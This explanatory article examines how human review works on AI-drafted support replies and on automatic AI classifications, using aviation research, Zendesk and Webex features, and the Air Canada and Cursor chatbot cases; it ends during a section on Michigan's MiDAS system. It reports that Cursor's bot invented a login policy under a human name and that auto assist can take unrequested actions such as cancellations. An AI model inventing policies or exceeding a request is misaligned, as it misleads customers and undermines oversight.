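# Human review of AI-written drafts and of automatic AI classifications

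## How a model's output takes effect: drafts, labels and review

Human review of AI output means having a person check what an AI model produces, before or after the output takes effect. Companies, hospitals and public offices rely on it because models that write text or sort documents make mistakes, and the mistakes often look like correct work. People in the field commonly call this arrangement a "human in the loop". The term covers very different levels of human involvement, from a lawyer who rewrites every line of a machine-written letter to a clerk who could, in principle, open a database and change a value that a model put there last week.

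Organisations use models in two ways that look alike but carry different risks. A model may write a draft, which has no effect until a person sends or signs it. Or it may assign a label, such as a category or a score, which software stores in a record or acts on straight away, so the label takes effect even if no person does anything. The same model can do both jobs on the same document.

### One email through a support system

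Suppose a company sells a subscription app. On Wednesday morning a customer writes that the company has charged her card twice, £48 each time. Her rent is due on Friday, and she needs one of the payments back before then.

A language model processes the email as it arrives and sets two fields in its record, the topic to "billing" and the priority to "low". The topic is right but the priority is wrong. Both values are automatic labels, which are categories, scores or field values that a model writes into a record without prior approval. A routing rule, which is ordinary software with no model in it, then puts low-priority billing emails into a queue that staff promise to answer within three working days. The priority is therefore an acted-on label, meaning an automatic label that triggers a further step, such as routing, refusal or payment, with no person in between.

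On Monday a support worker opens the email. (Support software usually calls this person an "agent", but that word now also means software that uses a model to take actions.) The reply box already holds a draft, which is model-written text that has no effect on its recipient until a person sends or signs it. The draft apologises for the double charge and promises a refund within 30 days. Company policy is five working days, so the worker corrects the deadline and presses "Send". This is the send step, in which a person explicitly releases a draft, with or without editing it.

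Below the draft, the worker sees an approval request, which is a prompt to allow or refuse one action that a system proposes. Here the action is a £48 refund to the customer's card. She can rewrite sentences in the draft, but she can only allow or refuse the refund, and she allows it.

| Step | What takes effect | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Model fills in "billing" and "low" | Two values enter the record | Nobody looks |
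| Routing rule picks the queue | The email waits until Monday | Nobody looks |
| Worker opens the email | Nothing new | May correct either label |
| Model writes a reply | Nothing yet | None so far |
| Worker edits and sends the reply | The customer receives it | Must act |
| System proposes the refund | The payment, if the worker allows it | Must act |
| Monthly report counts emails by label | Managers plan staffing from the totals | Nobody looks, unless someone audits the labels |

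The customer gets an accurate reply and her money, but both arrive after the rent was due. Review before sending worked as intended but didn't correct the error that hurt her, because that error was in a field set several steps earlier. Real products link labels and drafts even more closely. In Zendesk's support software, for example, administrators can use automatically assigned labels to determine which emails come with a suggested reply.

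### Consent and veto

Aviation worked through these arrangements decades before language models existed. Once flight computers could fly most of a route, designers had to decide when the computers should wait for the pilot. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish two policies. Under management by consent (or simply consent), the automation cannot act until a pilot explicitly agrees, while under management by exception (or veto), it acts on its own unless a pilot steps in. The Airbus A320's flight management system, for example, requires consent for a programmed descent from cruising altitude, which it does not begin until a pilot enables it.

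In *Automation management strategies* (2000), Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots on whether automation should act only with their consent or act unless they veto it. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often because it gave them control. Their preference shifted towards veto when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was of low importance. A queue of routine emails on a busy morning can meet all three conditions, which may be why letting labels take effect without approval seems too natural to need an argument. However, the survey recorded only preferences, which are poor evidence that people perform better under the policy they prefer.

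The engineer Thomas Sheridan's finer scale has ten levels of automation and appears in the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer proceeds. At level 7 the computer proceeds and then informs the human, and at level 8 it does so only if asked.

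The draft reply is at level 5. The same draft would be at level 6 if the software sent it after ten minutes unless the worker cancelled. The priority label is at level 7 at best, and at level 8 if the worker has to open a side panel to find it. She can overrule the label, but only after the routing rule has moved the email. She therefore has no real veto, which would require a delay between the decision and its effect, and someone watching during that delay.

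The policies also fail in different ways when people are absent. If half the support team is ill, drafts that need consent pile up unsent and customers hear nothing. Under veto, replies keep going out at full speed, including those with mistakes. A day's silence may well be worse than an occasional wrong answer when a customer asks about a password reset, but probably not when the reply refuses to pay an insurance claim.

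People can consent to things they have not understood. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios to study how time pressure, display design and the type of conflict affected their ability to make informed decisions about the machine's proposals. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes a 1999 simulator study in which time pressure significantly reduced pilots' ability to detect problems in how automation handled air traffic control clearances. Pilots were also less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one when the system loaded clearances into the flight computers automatically. Similarly, a support worker with forty emails waiting probably understands less of what she is releasing than one with four, though both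 have the same formal power over a draft.

### Stages of automation

One system can automate some parts of a job fully and leave others manual, so a single scale from manual to automatic can't fully describe it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can set the level of automation separately at each stage.

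The first three stages of handling the draft are highly automated. Software collects the email, and a model works out what the customer wants and proposes a reply. The fourth stage requires a person. The label goes through all four stages without one. The model only describes the email as "billing" and "low", which is part of the analysis stage, but the routing rule then uses that description to choose a queue and sends the email there. In this system, the label is therefore more fully automated than the draft, even though writing a customer three paragraphs seems a more daring use of AI than filling in one word in a database field.

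Parasuraman and colleagues start from the premise that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. The support worker used to read an email and write an answer. Now she checks a drafted answer against the email, and she can do this badly without noticing. If the draft leaves out the Friday deadline, she can discover the omission only by reading the original email.

People can forget that an automatic label replaced a human task. The National Research Council observes that once people hand a function to a machine completely, they eventually stop thinking of it as automation. Its example is the electric starter motor, which replaced the hand crank in cars. The same may happen with an email priority field. New staff who never sorted the inbox by hand may take "low" for a fact about the email rather than a guess.

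Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system over other available evidence. It leads to errors of commission, where people follow a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, where people miss something the system didn't flag. A worker makes the first kind of error if she sends the draft's 30-day promise even though the refund policy open on her other screen contradicts it. She makes the second kind if she overlooks the customer's deadline because no label flagged it.

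### Preventive and detective controls

Auditors distinguish between preventive and detective controls, and the distinction fits this case well. A control is a step that an organisation builds into its work to keep errors from doing damage. A preventive control stops an error before it takes effect, and a detective control finds it afterwards. For example, a shop might require a manager's key for large refunds as a preventive control and count the till at closing time as a detective one.

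The send step is preventive. The worker fixed the wrong refund period in the draft before the customer could see it. Correcting a stored field is detective. By the time the worker could have changed "low" to "urgent", the wrong value had been in the record since Wednesday and the routing rule had already used it. Her correction would still have kept one more mistake out of the monthly totals, but it could not have undone the customer's loss of her Friday.

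Delay also makes mistakes harder to detect. Olson points out that crews become less likely to find a mistake in an input to a cockpit system as more time passes before the system responds. Navigation data that a pilot enters before taxiing may not affect the flight until many hours later. In the support system the gap is five days, and a worker who meets an angry customer on Monday has little reason to connect that anger to a field that a model filled in the week before.

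Whether a control is preventive or detective depends on when the check happens, so an organisation can apply either type to drafts or labels. A supervisor who reads a sample of last week's sent replies is applying a detective control to drafts. A routing rule that held every email until a person had confirmed its priority would be a preventive control on labels. The US Government Accountability Office audits federal spending, and the latest edition of its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) emphasises giving priority to preventive controls. The main argument against doing so everywhere is the staff time required. At a thousand emails a day, taking one minute to confirm each label would add up to nearly seventeen hours of work, most of it spent on labels that were already right.

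### What an approval rate leaves out

A formal review step can run every day and still stop almost no wrong outputs. Two numbers describe how well a reviewer does: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects or stops, and the number of false corrections, which are correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects. Managers often have neither number, but the software automatically logs the approval rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers let through unchanged.

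Take 100 drafts of which 10 are wrong and 90 are right, and give the same batch to three imaginary reviewers.

| | Wrong drafts caught (of 10) | False corrections (of 90) | Approved unchanged (of 100) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 9 | 0 | 91 | 90% |
| Reviewer B | 6 | 3 | 91 | 60% |
| Reviewer C | 0 | 9 | 91 | 0% |

All three reviewers approve 91% of the drafts. Reviewer A approves one wrong reply, while Reviewer C approves all ten and changes nine good ones. If each of those changes introduces a mistake, customers receive 19 wrong replies, compared with 10 if nobody had reviewed the drafts.

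The arithmetic behind the table is short. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then:

approval rate = 1 − *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

The approval rate alone is not enough to determine how accurate the model is or how many of its errors workers catch. If approval climbs from 91% to 97% over a year, the model may have improved, or the workers may have stopped reading. Even a rate of 100% could mean either that every output was correct or that nobody read them. To learn the catch rate, someone has to know independently which outputs were wrong, either from a second, more careful reading or by planting known mistakes among the real outputs.

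The catch rate for labels also depends on how many of them people look at. A draft appears in front of a person before it is sent, but a stored label may go unseen. If a log lists a label as "unchanged", you can't tell from the log whether somebody checked it or nobody opened it. Suppose workers look at one label in five and correct 60% of the wrong ones they see. If errors are as common in the labels they skip, they correct 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, of all wrong labels.

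## Drafts that a person must send

How well a send step protects the customer depends on what the software shows the worker and what it asks her to do.

### Inside a send step

Zendesk's auto assist uses a language model to write replies for support workers. When a worker opens a ticket, the record of one customer's conversation, a draft appears in place of the usual empty reply box. According to Zendesk's instructions for workers, she can click "Approve" to send the draft unchanged, or click into it and rewrite it. An "Undo" button restores the original wording. She can also dismiss the draft and write her own reply. After three dismissals, auto assist stops making suggestions in that conversation.

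Some drafts come with an action attached, such as refunding an order. The worker can remove the action but can't edit it. Everything she approves goes out under her name, and Zendesk says customers aren't aware of auto assist during the exchange.

Administrators decide which tickets get drafts, and they can use two modes. In the tag mode, auto assist offers a draft on every ticket that carries a particular tag, which is a keyword attached to the record. An automatic rule can add the tag to, say, every email about refunds. In the confidence mode, the software scores each draft and shows only those above a threshold. The score reflects whether the draft:

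- draws on retrieved knowledge
- gives a complete and logical response
- addresses the customer's precise issue
- avoids invented information
- moves the customer closer to a solution.

If a draft scores too low, the worker gets an ordinary reply box, though she can still ask for a suggestion. When both modes are on, tagged tickets get drafts whatever the drafts' scores, so a worker can't assume that a draft on her screen has passed the threshold. The threshold may also make the remaining errors harder to spot, because any wrong draft that passes it has been scored as likely to be right.

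In Cisco's Webex software for contact centres, a worker opens a side panel, asks for help, and copies the suggested text into her email or chat, according to Webex's guide for workers. Copying is slower and takes more effort than clicking "Approve", but people can copy a paragraph without reading it.

Webex also gives workers more control over actions than Zendesk does. Webex's *Understand and manage AI-suggested actions* describes a "moderated" mode, in which the assistant fills in a form and the worker can correct the fields before approving it. If the order number is wrong, she can type the right one, whereas a Zendesk worker would have to remove the whole action and do the job herself. Webex records the original suggestion and any changes, so managers can see what workers corrected, but not which errors they missed.

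Administrators can switch this review off. Webex's *Configure actions for AI Assistant skills*, which is early-access documentation and may change, describes an "Agent Review required" setting. If the administrator sets it to "No", the action runs without approval. Webex recommends review for high-stakes actions and sensitive data but leaves each company to decide which actions those are.

### Why a send step should protect customers

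The argument that a send step keeps the model's errors away from customers has five premises:

1. The worker reads the draft.
2. The error is visible in the text or easy to check.
3. The worker knows enough to recognise it.
4. The worker is free to reject the draft.
5. Nothing has taken effect before she sends it.

The worker stops an error only if the first four premises all hold, so modest weaknesses compound. Suppose she reads 90% of the wrong drafts, the error is checkable in 90% of those, she recognises 90% of the checkable errors, and she is free to act on 90% of the errors she recognises. She then stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of the wrong drafts. These figures are invented, and the measured catch rates come later. The fifth premise determines how much good it does to stop a draft, since rejecting the text can't undo something that has already happened.

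A worker is likely to read the draft when a customer disputes a £900 invoice and she knows that she will have to defend her answer. She is less likely to read the fortieth password-reset email of the afternoon, when she recognises the first line and clicks "Approve". The software records the same approval in both cases. Even an edit doesn't prove that she read the whole draft, because she may have looked at only the greeting and fixed that.

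**The error is visible or easy to check.** A wrong refund deadline, like the one promised to the customer who was charged twice, takes seconds to check, especially if the software links to the policy. Zendesk (2025) added such links in November 2025 for workers who have permission to open the procedure or article behind a draft. But if a draft wrongly tells a customer that her second charge is a temporary hold that her bank will release, the worker can't spot the error from the wording and would have to open the payment system to find it.

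Some errors never appear on the worker's screen. If a company uses Zendesk's automatic translation, the worker approves a reply in her own language and the customer receives it in another. She can preview the translation, but this helps only if she can read that language. A suggested macro, a prepared reply that can also change fields in the ticket, may include an attachment that she can't preview but that the customer receives when she approves the macro. Administrators can also let auto assist use restricted internal articles, even for workers who can't open them, so a worker could send a customer confidential information without knowing it was confidential.

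**The worker knows enough to recognise the error.** Someone who has handled billing for three years will notice a refund period that the company has never offered. A new colleague may not notice that a draft wrongly tells a customer that the app works with an old version of her accounting software. Webex promotes its suggestions to new staff as a "real-time mentor" that speeds up their training. New staff may well gain the most from good drafts, but they are the least able to recognise errors.

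Workers are free to reject a draft. Dismissing one in Zendesk takes one click, and a worker who has time to write her own answer loses little by doing so. But if her manager expects twelve closed tickets an hour and a proper rewrite takes ten minutes, rewriting puts her behind. Managers can also see how often staff accept the model's suggestions, because Zendesk shows administrators a seven-day acceptance rate and Webex reports an adoption rate. Neither company tells managers to treat these rates as targets, but a manager who does gives workers a reason to approve drafts they doubt.

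**Deleting a draft prevents harm only if nothing has taken effect before sending.** If a draft gives the wrong opening hours, the worker can delete it and no harm is done. But Zendesk lets administrators pre-approve certain actions, which auto assist then carries out without asking the worker. Suppose a company has pre-approved cancellations, a customer asks how she could cancel her subscription next year, and auto assist cancels it immediately and drafts a confirmation. The worker can delete the message, but the subscription is already cancelled. Zendesk says that actions that change data, such as refunds, still need approval in most cases.

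### Four harder cases

#### A reply that goes out after a delay

Zendesk also sells AI agents that answer customers without a support worker, and administrators can make them wait some minutes before replying by email. Zendesk's *Delaying automatic ticket responses for email AI agents* explains that customers often overlook an instant answer because they mistake it for an automatic confirmation. The delay is meant to prevent this, not to give a person time to step in.

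Workers don't send the reply themselves and can't block it, since they can't see it in the ticket system until it goes out. Zendesk recommends hiding the tickets from them until then. The delay applies only to the text, so any actions run immediately.

#### Approving many drafts at once

A screen might list forty drafts above a button marked "Approve all". Clicking the button is an explicit act by a person, so it counts as a send step, but whether it protects anyone depends on what the reviewer did beforehand. If the drafts average 120 words, reading all 4,800 words takes 20 minutes at 240 words a minute, not counting the customers' emails. If the log shows that the reviewer opened the list one minute before approving it, she can't have read most of the drafts.

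Bulk approval makes more sense when all forty customers get the same text, such as an apology for Tuesday's outage, because the worker can check the wording properly once. The main remaining risk is that the list includes customers whom the outage didn't affect, so she should check the list too.

#### A missing warning

A customer asks how to delete her account because she wants to stop paying. The draft gives the correct steps but leaves out that deletion also erases the photos she stored in the app. A worker could check every sentence against the help pages and still miss the omission.

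To catch this error, she has to ask what the customer needs to know and then look for it in the draft. She might have thought of the photos if she had written the reply from scratch, but a finished answer draws her attention to what is already there. Zendesk's confidence score accounts for completeness, but the scoring system can miss the same omission. A more dependable fix is for someone who knows the risk to write it down in advance. Zendesk administrators can add manual instructions to a procedure, such as "Check that the customer has saved her photos", which workers mark as completed.

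#### A wrong label behind the draft

A label can affect what a draft contains, as well as which emails get one. In Zendesk, a rule can add tags to a ticket based on a model's prediction of what the customer wants, and administrators can limit a procedure to tickets with certain tags.

Suppose a small firm writes to cancel its business contract. The model labels the email as a consumer cancellation, and a rule adds the matching tag. This makes the consumer procedure available to auto assist, which drafts a reply offering a full refund within 14 days, although the firm's contract allows no refund.

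If the worker's screen doesn't show the label, she has little reason to suspect the draft. She may follow the link to its source and find that the procedure does provide for a refund within 14 days. That procedure is for a different kind of customer, but she would have to look up the firm's contract to find the error. If the same rule also adds the tag that switches on drafts, the confidence threshold wouldn't stop the draft either, because tickets with that tag get suggestions whatever their score.

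### When approved replies become sources

An error that a reviewer misses in one reply can reappear in later drafts, because Zendesk's auto assist can use similar solved tickets as a source when it finds no relevant procedure or help article. Zendesk (2025) completed the rollout of this feature in June 2025, and companies didn't have to turn it on themselves.

Suppose a customer asks whether she will keep her saved files if she changes the email address on her account. No help article covers the question. The draft wrongly says yes, and the worker approves it. The customer thanks the worker, who marks the ticket as solved. A week later another customer asks the same thing. Auto assist finds the solved ticket and drafts the same wrong answer, which now appears to have a colleague's approval.

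Zendesk says it uses these tickets because they reflect real conversations and contain knowledge the company already has. They often do, and a worker's good correction can spread in the same way as a mistake. But "solved" means only that the conversation ended. A customer who believes a wrong answer may have no reason to write back until she loses her files.

Auto assist uses old tickets when it finds no procedure or help article, so topics with neither are the most exposed to repeated mistakes. Workers also have the least to check a draft against on these topics. Zendesk now shows workers when a draft came from similar tickets, but a worker who checks a mistaken draft against the earlier ticket will find the same mistake there.

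Reuse can also spread one error to many customers. If 50 more customers ask about moving their files, every draft repeats the error, and workers catch it 60% of the time, 20 customers still get the wrong answer. Fixing one draft doesn't remove the original ticket from the pool, although each corrected reply adds a better example that auto assist might use instead. Zendesk's *Turning on similar tickets EAP* describes a related feature that shows workers old tickets and ranks recent ones higher. If auto assist uses the same ranking, newer mistakes may spread faster because it could use a recent wrong answer instead of an older correct one.

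Errors can also spread in other ways. Within a single conversation, auto assist takes earlier approved replies into account, so a wrong deadline that a worker approves on Monday can reappear in Tuesday's draft. Zendesk also generates draft procedures for administrators from a sample of their tickets. If an administrator publishes one without noticing a mistake, the mistake becomes official guidance, and a later draft that repeats it will match the procedure when a worker checks.

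Happy Plugins' *AI Draft Answers* describes an add-on for Help Scout, another support system, that also builds its knowledge base partly from a team's earlier conversations. It can be hard to tell later which replies a model wrote. In the support tool Productlane, the "Drafted by AI" badge disappears as soon as a worker starts typing in the draft, even if they only add a comma, and Productlane says the software then treats the text as the worker's own.

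The simplest way to break the loop in Zendesk is to publish a correct article or procedure on the topic. Auto assist uses old tickets only when it finds no such guidance, so publishing one accurate page could help more than correcting dozens of drafts.

### Two cases with no send step

#### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page that said the policy didn't cover requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer and paid $1,630.36 for two flights.

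Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund, and the dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

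A worker who had to send the reply would probably have caught this error if they had read it carefully. The correct rule was one click away, and Air Canada employees later told Moffatt that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. But having a person involved wasn't enough. Moffatt phoned an Air Canada representative on the day of the chatbot conversation and asked how large the discount would be. The tribunal found no evidence that they discussed applying after the flight. The representative may have known the rule, but there is no sign that the chatbot's answer came up.

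A send step might not have been the best remedy either. Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked, so the wording may have come from a language model or from a fixed script. If it was a script, one review before publication could have corrected the answer for every customer, without a worker approving each reply. A send step also wouldn't necessarily have protected the airline from liability. It might have helped Air Canada argue that it had taken reasonable care, but the tribunal didn't have to consider that question.

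#### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. Some emailed customer support, and "Sam" replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that there was no new policy and that "Sam" was an AI bot. The story spread among software developers, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

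Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, apologised and said customers could use several machines. The Register's account, reproduced in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, traces the logouts to a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which events occur. The race condition created unwanted login sessions on slow connections.

A worker who knew Cursor's rules well would have stopped the reply, but a new one might have let it through. Cursor had recently changed how it secured login sessions, so a new limit on devices would have sounded plausible. The new worker would probably have had to ask an engineer whether the limit existed, because companies rarely publish lists of policies they don't have.

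That question could also have helped reveal a bug, because a worker who saw several similar complaints soon after a software change might have suspected one. The bot's answer instead gave customers a reason to stop reporting the problem. Stopping the email wouldn't have fixed the logouts, but the company could have told customers honestly that it was investigating.

After the incident, Truell said that Cursor now clearly labelled any AI responses it used for email support, and used AI-assisted responses as the "first filter" for those emails. A label gives customers a reason to doubt a strange answer, but they still have to check it themselves, which is hard when they wrote to support because they didn't know the answer.

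## Labels that are stored or acted on automatically

A label can take effect before anyone opens the email, whereas a draft has no effect until a worker sends it. Zendesk's intelligent triage, which classifies new support tickets automatically, is an example of labels taking effect before review.

### How an email gets its labels

When an email arrives, a model reads the subject line and the first message. According to Zendesk's *Automatically classifying tickets with intelligent triage*, it then fills in three fields:

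- topic, or what the customer is writing about
- sentiment, on a five-step scale from "Very Negative" to "Very Positive"
- language, from about 150 possibilities.

Each field has a companion field that records how likely its value is to be right. Zendesk (2026) renamed the "intent" field "topic" in June, but some accounts still show the old name. Customers who bought the feature before the change also get a tag for each value, such as "language__de" for German, which administrators can use in rules and reports.

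Zendesk's intelligent triage doesn't predict a ticket's priority, but administrators can set it with a trigger, a rule that runs when a ticket meets certain conditions. Zendesk's sample trigger for routing by topic applies to new tickets that have the chosen topic and no reply from a worker. It assigns the ticket to a team and gives it the priority the administrator picked. Administrators can exclude labels with low confidence, but the sample makes this optional.

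The customer who was charged twice could therefore miss her rent deadline even if the model made no mistake. It would probably label her email "billing", and an administrator might have made billing emails low priority. A rule that speeds up replies to very negative emails might not help her either, because Zendesk has tuned the model so that a ticket doesn't count as negative just because the customer has a problem. A polite email about a double charge could be labeled "Neutral". The model classifies the customer's own text, so her wording can affect the label, whether or not she intends it to.

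A worker can correct a wrong topic, but this won't necessarily send the ticket to the right team. Zendesk's sample trigger adds a tag the first time it runs on a ticket, and the tag stops the trigger from running on that ticket again, so the worker has to reroute it herself.

Her correction doesn't improve the model either. Zendesk states in its instructions for changing labels that "agents can't train the model". Those instructions still use the old name "intent", and Zendesk's overview under the new name doesn't mention training. If the model mislabels a hundred customers' emails in the same way, correcting the first label doesn't fix the other ninety-nine. But administrators can, as Zendesk suggests, run a report on workers' changes to find topics that the model often gets wrong, and then adjust their rules.

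These reports can mislead, because the topic of an email may differ from the cause of the problem. In *Allow Intelligent Triage intents to use all ticket interactions*, a post on Zendesk's user forum, Hege12 (2025) complains that customers often describe symptoms, while workers discover the real issue later. Suppose a customer writes that the app keeps locking her out, and a worker finds that her card has expired. "Login" was the right label for the email, and Zendesk tells workers to base any changes on the first message. If the worker changes the topic to "billing" anyway, the record becomes more useful to anyone studying why customers get locked out, but the report counts the change as a model error.

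Administrators can also have the model update topic and sentiment each time the customer replies. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, has turned this on for sentiment, according to its *Sentiment* (2026). For email, the new value reflects the customer's latest message, so it still leaves out what the worker has learned.

### Stored, shown and acted-on labels

The harm a wrong label can do depends on whether an organisation stores it only for reports, shows it to a person who decides what to do, or lets software act on it.

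| Grade of label | Example | Effect of a wrong value | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored only | Sentiment feeds a monthly chart | The chart is slightly off | Someone who audits the tickets |
| Shown | A worker sees the topic above the email | The worker may start from the wrong idea | The worker, if she reads the email |
| Acted on | "Spam" sends the email to a low-priority queue | The customer waits or gets no reply | The customer, and perhaps nobody else |

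The grade depends on how the label is used, so one field can have several grades. For example, the same sentiment value might be used in a chart, appear on the worker's screen and trigger a faster reply.

GitLab uses an AI tool to help staff choose a product category for each support ticket. The tool shows suggested categories with a confidence percentage and leaves out any below 76%. GitLab's *Product Category Field* advises staff to always review the suggestions before they fill in the field. A suggested label therefore works like a draft, because no category is recorded until a person enters it.

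Workers may never see the labels that software acts on. According to Zendesk's *Configuring how intelligent triage classifications appear for agents*, companies that use several ticket forms must add the label fields to those forms before workers can see or change them there. A company could therefore route every email by topic without showing its staff the topic.

Labels that are accurate enough for a report may not be accurate enough to act on. Suppose 100 of 1,000 emails ask to cancel a subscription. The model correctly labels 80 of them, misses 20, and wrongly puts the same label on 20 other emails. The monthly report shows 100 cancellation requests, which is the correct total. But if a trigger sends a link to the cancellation page in reply to every email with that label, one in five of those replies goes to a customer who asked about something else.

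Zendesk's *Intelligent triage use cases and workflows* includes a recipe for this kind of reply. The trigger sends instructions or a link and marks the ticket as solved, but leaves the conversation open in case the topic was wrong. Zendesk asks administrators to consider whether they can accept some wrong matches, since customers can write back. Accepting them may be reasonable for questions about the returns policy, but it is riskier when the model mistakes a report of a stolen card for a refund request, because the customer may wait for a person to contact her instead of replying to an automatic message.

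#### When someone builds a rule on an old field

A stored label can be acted on as soon as somebody writes a rule that uses it, without any change to the model or the field. Suppose an administrator turns on sentiment classification in January for a monthly chart, checks ten tickets and finds the values accurate enough. In June, a colleague writes a rule that puts very negative emails at the front of the queue. The field now affects how long every customer waits, but it has only been tested for use in a chart.

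The meaning of the field may also have changed in the meantime. If someone in April set the field to update after each reply, values on tickets created since then describe the customer's latest email, while values on older tickets still describe her first. The June rule would then act on a different kind of value from the one the administrator checked in January.

Zendesk recommends collecting labels for about two weeks and checking whether they match customers' first messages before changing any workflows. This should reveal common errors but can miss rare ones. A company that gets three emails a week about hacked accounts would have only six to check. Even if the model labelled all six correctly, its error rate could still be 10%, because a model with that error rate would get all six right about 53% of the time.

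Acting on labels can save time. Zendesk estimates that automatic triage and routing can save 30 to 60 seconds per ticket, which comes to between 8 and 17 hours a day for a company with 1,000 daily emails. Labels used only in reports don't save that time. Zendesk's webinar invitation, *Turn Your Copilot Insights into Workflows* (2026), claims that the data is "only valuable if you're using it to build workflows". It offers to help customers create their first workflow in a few minutes, though testing whether the labels are accurate enough for that workflow is likely to take much longer.

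### Why wrong labels go unnoticed

A worker can check the sentences in a draft against a policy or a customer's account, but a label such as "spam" comes with no reasons to check. A confidence value of "High" doesn't show what the model based the label on. To find out whether the label is right, she has to read the email and classify it herself. This may take only a few seconds, so label errors can be easier to confirm than draft errors. But workers have little reason to do this, especially when the label is meant to save them from sorting the email.

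People are more likely to notice label errors that create work than errors that remove it. If a login question reaches the billing team, someone there has to pass it on and may complain about the routing. If a genuine email goes to the spam queue, nobody has extra work, and the support team may even appear to work faster.

Zendesk's sample spam trigger sends emails to a chosen team at low priority when the model labels them "spam" with high confidence. Zendesk warns administrators to check first that genuine tickets aren't getting this label. According to its guidance on incorrect predictions, the topic model often labels emails as "spam" when they are in a language it doesn't support. Text that other software adds to a message, such as data from a phone system, can also cause errors.

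The guidance includes a trigger that clears the topic and sentiment of emails in unsupported languages before any routing rule runs. It lists 19 supported languages, not including Greek, though Zendesk may have added more since. Suppose a company hasn't set up the trigger, and a customer writes in Greek that someone has taken over her account. If the model labels her email "spam" with high confidence, it goes to a queue that staff rarely read. The confidence condition keeps her email out of that queue only if the model tends to give low confidence scores to emails in languages it can't handle.

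Reports of workers' corrections won't reveal this problem, because tickets that nobody opens generate no corrections.

Label errors also accumulate in statistics. Random mistakes can partly cancel out, as in the cancellation example, but mistakes that all go in one direction don't. If the classifier labels most Greek emails as spam, managers see a lot of spam and few requests from Greece. They may then decide not to hire a Greek speaker, which makes it less likely that anyone will discover the error.

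Rules that combine labels have more ways to go wrong. If topic, sentiment and language are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right for about 86% of emails. An error can also spread beyond the support system. Zendesk describes a trigger that forwards a customer's name, email address and message to an outside team when the customer asks to change their contact details. If the model has misclassified the email, correcting the topic later won't recall the forwarded information.

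### Actions approved in advance

Auto assist carries out pre-approved actions without asking a worker. Zendesk (2026) rolled out this feature from 24 to 26 February. The software logs each action, so a worker can see afterwards that it happened.

Zendesk recommends this setting for actions that only read data, such as checking where a parcel is, and for actions that workers usually accept. It advises companies to keep asking workers before an action changes data, such as a refund. These recommendations can conflict when workers usually accept an action that changes data. For example, they might accept 99% of the delivery address changes that auto assist proposes. The advice about changing data seems safer, since sending a parcel to the wrong address does more harm than looking up its location twice.

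Zendesk also warns that auto assist may run pre-approved actions in a different order from the procedure, or run them when earlier conditions haven't been met. Suppose the procedure is to check that a customer bought her shoes within the last 30 days and then issue a prepaid return label. If she asks for a label in her first message, auto assist might issue it before checking the date. A company can reduce this risk by building the date check into the software that issues labels, so that it rejects requests for older purchases whatever order auto assist follows.

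#### What a high acceptance rate can show

The acceptance rate has the same weakness as the approval rate for drafts, because workers may accept actions without checking them. Zendesk calculates it as the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. The main figure on its dashboard also combines replies with actions, so administrators need to look up the rate for the action they want to pre-approve.

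Imagine that auto assist proposes two kinds of action 1,000 times each, and that workers refuse only wrong proposals.

| | Address change | Plan upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong proposals that workers refuse | 20 | 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong actions with approval | 0 | 180 |
| Wrong actions without approval | 20 | 200 |

Pre-approval adds 20 wrong actions in each case. Administrators can therefore use a high acceptance rate to limit their estimate of how many errors pre-approval could add. If workers refuse only 2% of proposals, removing their approval can add at most 20 errors per 1,000 proposals, provided that the proposals stay the same.

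But at the same 98%, workers already let through 180 wrong plan upgrades out of 1,000, so the company should improve the proposals or the review before it considers removing approval.

An action's past acceptance rate may also be a poor guide to how it performs after pre-approval. Workers may have refused proposals that came too early in the conversation, and auto assist would now carry out proposals like these. Once the action runs automatically, workers no longer accept or refuse it, so the acceptance rate can't show whether the action later becomes less accurate.

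### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify unemployment benefit fraud and impose penalties, often with no official involved. MiDAS followed fixed rules and wasn't a modern AI model. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

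MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits that people claimed. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who received messages electronically had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they had knowingly misled the state. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the person said that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to determine intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

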